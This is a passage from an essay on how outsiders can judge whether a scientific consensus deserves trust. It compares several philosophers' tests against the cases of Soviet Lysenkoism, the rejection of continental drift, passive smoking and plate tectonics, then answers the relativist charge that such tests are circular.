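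Oreskes adopted many of Longino's ideas in 2019. She now asks whether the members of a community have different perspectives and methods, whether dissenters have had a proper hearing, whether the community is open to new information, and whether it is demographically diverse. She trusts an agreement most when it follows long and vigorous argument. Solomon doubts that science generally aims at agreement, since the same accidental influences produce agreement at some times and dissent at others. Miller used to reject tests of how a community reached its agreement, because a good process can have a bad result. He now thinks these tests complement tests of the result, since in practice both rely on much the same facts.

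### Counting to 95 per cent

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposed the simplest test in a 2023 book. He thinks a scientific claim is "future-proof", meaning that scientists will not have to give it up, if at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. His examples include the claim that the earth has an iron core.

An outsider can apply this test only if somebody has surveyed the scientists. In June 2023 Vickers and colleagues asked about 20,000 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries how far they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. About a third replied, which is a good result for such a survey but makes it hard to establish whether agreement meets a threshold of 95 per cent. If 98 per cent of those who replied agreed with a claim, but only 90 per cent of the others would have, the true figure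 would be about 93 per cent. The survey also went to scientists of every kind, so someone has to decide whose opinion about a virus should count.

Miller adds that the test would stop working if scientists tried to pass it, because they might then pressure dissenters, and that it assumes science will go on working roughly as it does now. It also matters that the consensus is international. In early 2020 the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in Britain. A report by two parliamentary committees later criticised the government for not questioning this advice and for not being open enough to what other countries were doing.

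Even a well-established claim may not apply to the case at hand. After radioactive fallout reached Cumbria in northern England in 1986, radiologists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the pasture and lambs would soon fall, and they were repeatedly wrong. Their model was based on clay soils, which bind caesium, but in Cumbria's acid peat, plants kept taking it up. A survey might well have found that nearly all radiologists supported the model, since it was right about clay.

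### Three agreements that deserved no trust

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their environment. Soviet geneticists still argued with him publicly in the 1930s, so there was no consensus to test. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison three years later. *Lysenkoism against Genetics* (Borinskaya et al., 2019) describes the decisive session of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences, which Lysenko organised with Stalin's approval and which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. The authorities prohibited genetics research, and biologists who opposed Lysenko risked being sent to labour camps.

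This agreement fails every proposed test from August 1948 at the latest, provided one counts biologists outside the Soviet Union. Tucker's test is the easiest to apply, because an outsider needs to know only about the coercion, not about plants. A survey of Soviet biologists in 1949 would probably have found more than 95 per cent agreement, and the session had sharply narrowed the range of opinion, so neither a threshold nor a narrow range of opinion by itself rules out a coerced consensus.

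American geologists agreed for decades, without coercion, that the continents do not move. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912 that the continents were once joined and had drifted apart. This explained why fossils of the same land plants and reptiles, and traces of the same ancient ice, turn up on widely separated continents. At a symposium in New York in 1926 most American speakers rejected the idea. They raised the serious objection that the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak. But they explained the fossils by land bridges that had since disappeared, and it was hard to see how these could have sunk into the ocean floor, which is made of denser rock. Oreskes argued in a 1999 history that they also disliked Wegener's way of working, because they thought a good geologist should keep several hypotheses open while collecting facts.

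Geologists elsewhere were more divided. Alexander du Toit in South Africa defended drift, and around 1930 Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below could move continents. By then an outsider using Solomon's test would have known that the American consensus was unwarranted, because drift had some success that its rivals lacked. An outsider using Vickers's test would probably have reached the same conclusion by asking geologists everywhere, but not by asking only Americans.

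Tucker's advice about dissenters could have misled someone judging the debate over continental drift. Many supporters of drift had worked in the southern hemisphere, and a critic might have used this shared background to explain their opinion. It did explain their opinion, but because they had seen the rocks there, which were evidence for drift. Longino's norms do not clearly settle the case, since Wegener's supporters had a public hearing in 1926 and their opponents replied to them.

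The table shows how someone applying each test at the time would probably have judged the three agreements.

| Test | Soviet biology after August 1948 | American rejection of drift, about 1930 | Imagined agreement on passive smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoerced, varied and large group (Tucker's conditions) | Fails | Fails if one counts foreign geologists | Fails once the funding is known |
| Shared standards, several kinds of evidence, social diversity (Miller's conditions) | Fails | Fails | Fails once the funding is known |
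| Open criticism (Longino's norms) | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| One theory has all the success (Solomon's condition) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Complete and many-sided review (Stegenga's criteria) | Fails | Unclear | Passes unless reviewers check the funding |
| Marks of a good theory (Oreskes's 2007 list) | Fails | Unclear | Passes |
| 95 per cent of a large, diverse, international community (Vickers's threshold) | Fails | Probably fails | Passes unless diversity includes funding |

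Miller's conditions do best, but he designed them with the tobacco case in mind. All three agreements were bad ones, so a test that rejected every consensus would score perfectly. The agreement on plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents, is a useful control. By about 1970 geologists in many countries accepted the theory because of the magnetism of old rocks, the pattern of magnetism on the ocean floor and the location of earthquakes. Since the 1980s scientists have used radio telescopes and satellites to measure the continents moving by a few centimetres a year. The agreement passes most of the tests, including Miller's.

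### Testing one consensus with another

Anyone who applies these tests relies on other scientific findings. To distrust the agreement on passive smoking, one has to believe that researchers tend to reach the conclusions their sponsors want, a tendency that researchers have themselves studied and largely agree exists. We need scientific knowledge to judge whether two kinds of evidence are really different, or to decide who belongs to the community whose opinions Vickers would count. Miller's view that diverse groups generally judge better also rests on social research.

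One reader of Godfrey's post objected that Tucker's test would not settle disputes, because people who used to argue about whether a claim is true would argue instead about whether its supporters form the right kind of consensus.

The relativist can use this to argue that the tests are viciously circular. Suppose we trust the research on sponsorship because the researchers agree. We then have to test their agreement, which includes asking who funds them, perhaps health charities that campaign against tobacco. To judge whether that funding matters, we need the research on sponsorship. If we rely on other research instead, we have to test that too, and so on without end.

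A creationist could apply Tucker's test and get the opposite result. He might argue that biologists share secular training and depend on the same few agencies for grants, so a common bias explains why they accept evolution. He and Tucker would disagree about which shared features bias people's judgment, and each would rely on what his own community believes about that.

Methods for combining evidence face a similar difficulty. Many doctors rank randomised trials above other studies, but Miller argues that relying on this ranking just because it is widely accepted would beg the question. Stegenga adds that it is hard to check whether such a method leads to the truth. We would need an independent sign of the truth, but that sign would be more evidence, which the method should already have included.

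Stegenga allows an exception where people can see whether predictions come true, as with eclipses. He thinks this exception seldom helps in medicine, where a doctor learns less about a drug from her own patients than the original trials showed, because she and her patients both expect it to work.

The case against the relativist begins with the difference between a claim that supports itself and two claims that people check separately. Barnes and Bero could compare the reviews' conclusions with their authors' tobacco ties without assuming that passive smoking is harmful or harmless. If authors with and without those ties had reached the same conclusions equally often, there would have been much less reason to distrust the sponsored studies. Engineers check a pressure gauge against a column of mercury in much the same way, although they know about mercury only from other measurements. The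 process is circular in the sense that scientists never step outside science, but any of these checks could have had a different result.

Many of the facts that the tests require can be known without scientific research. A Soviet biologist didn't need sociology to know that Vavilov was in prison, or that frightened people say what the authorities want to hear. Research is needed more for judging the strength of an influence, such as sponsorship, than for noticing it.

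The disagreement with the creationist is also less hopeless than it looks, because he and Tucker can both check whether devout Christian biologists accept evolution and whether biologists change their minds once they retire and no longer need grants. The creationist can always blame the consensus on some other feature that biologists share, but eventually he will have to say that the bias comes from studying biology. By that standard, no group of experts could pass the test on any subject, including the doctors and engineers he trusts.

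Checking of this kind works only if the checkers are free of the pressures they are checking for. In the Soviet Union of 1949, someone who compared biologists' claims with those of newspapers, philosophers and agricultural officials would have found them consistent, because the same state controlled them all. Evidence against Lysenko had to come from abroad or from the fields. The circle was vicious there, and nobody can prove in advance that no similar pressure affects science everywhere. But whether one does is a question of fact, which people can investigate to some extent by comparing different countries, sponsors and disciplines.

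Nobody seems to have checked on a large scale how well these tests work. Stegenga knew of few assessments of consensus conferences, and Solomon noted in 2007 that nobody had examined whether the National Institutes of Health's conferences reach more accurate conclusions than other methods do. Historians could take a large sample of scientific agreements from 1930, apply each test using only what people knew then, and count how many of the agreements that passed have survived. They would usually have to rely on a later consensus to decide which agreements were right, but on some questions, such as whether continents move, they could use direct measurements.
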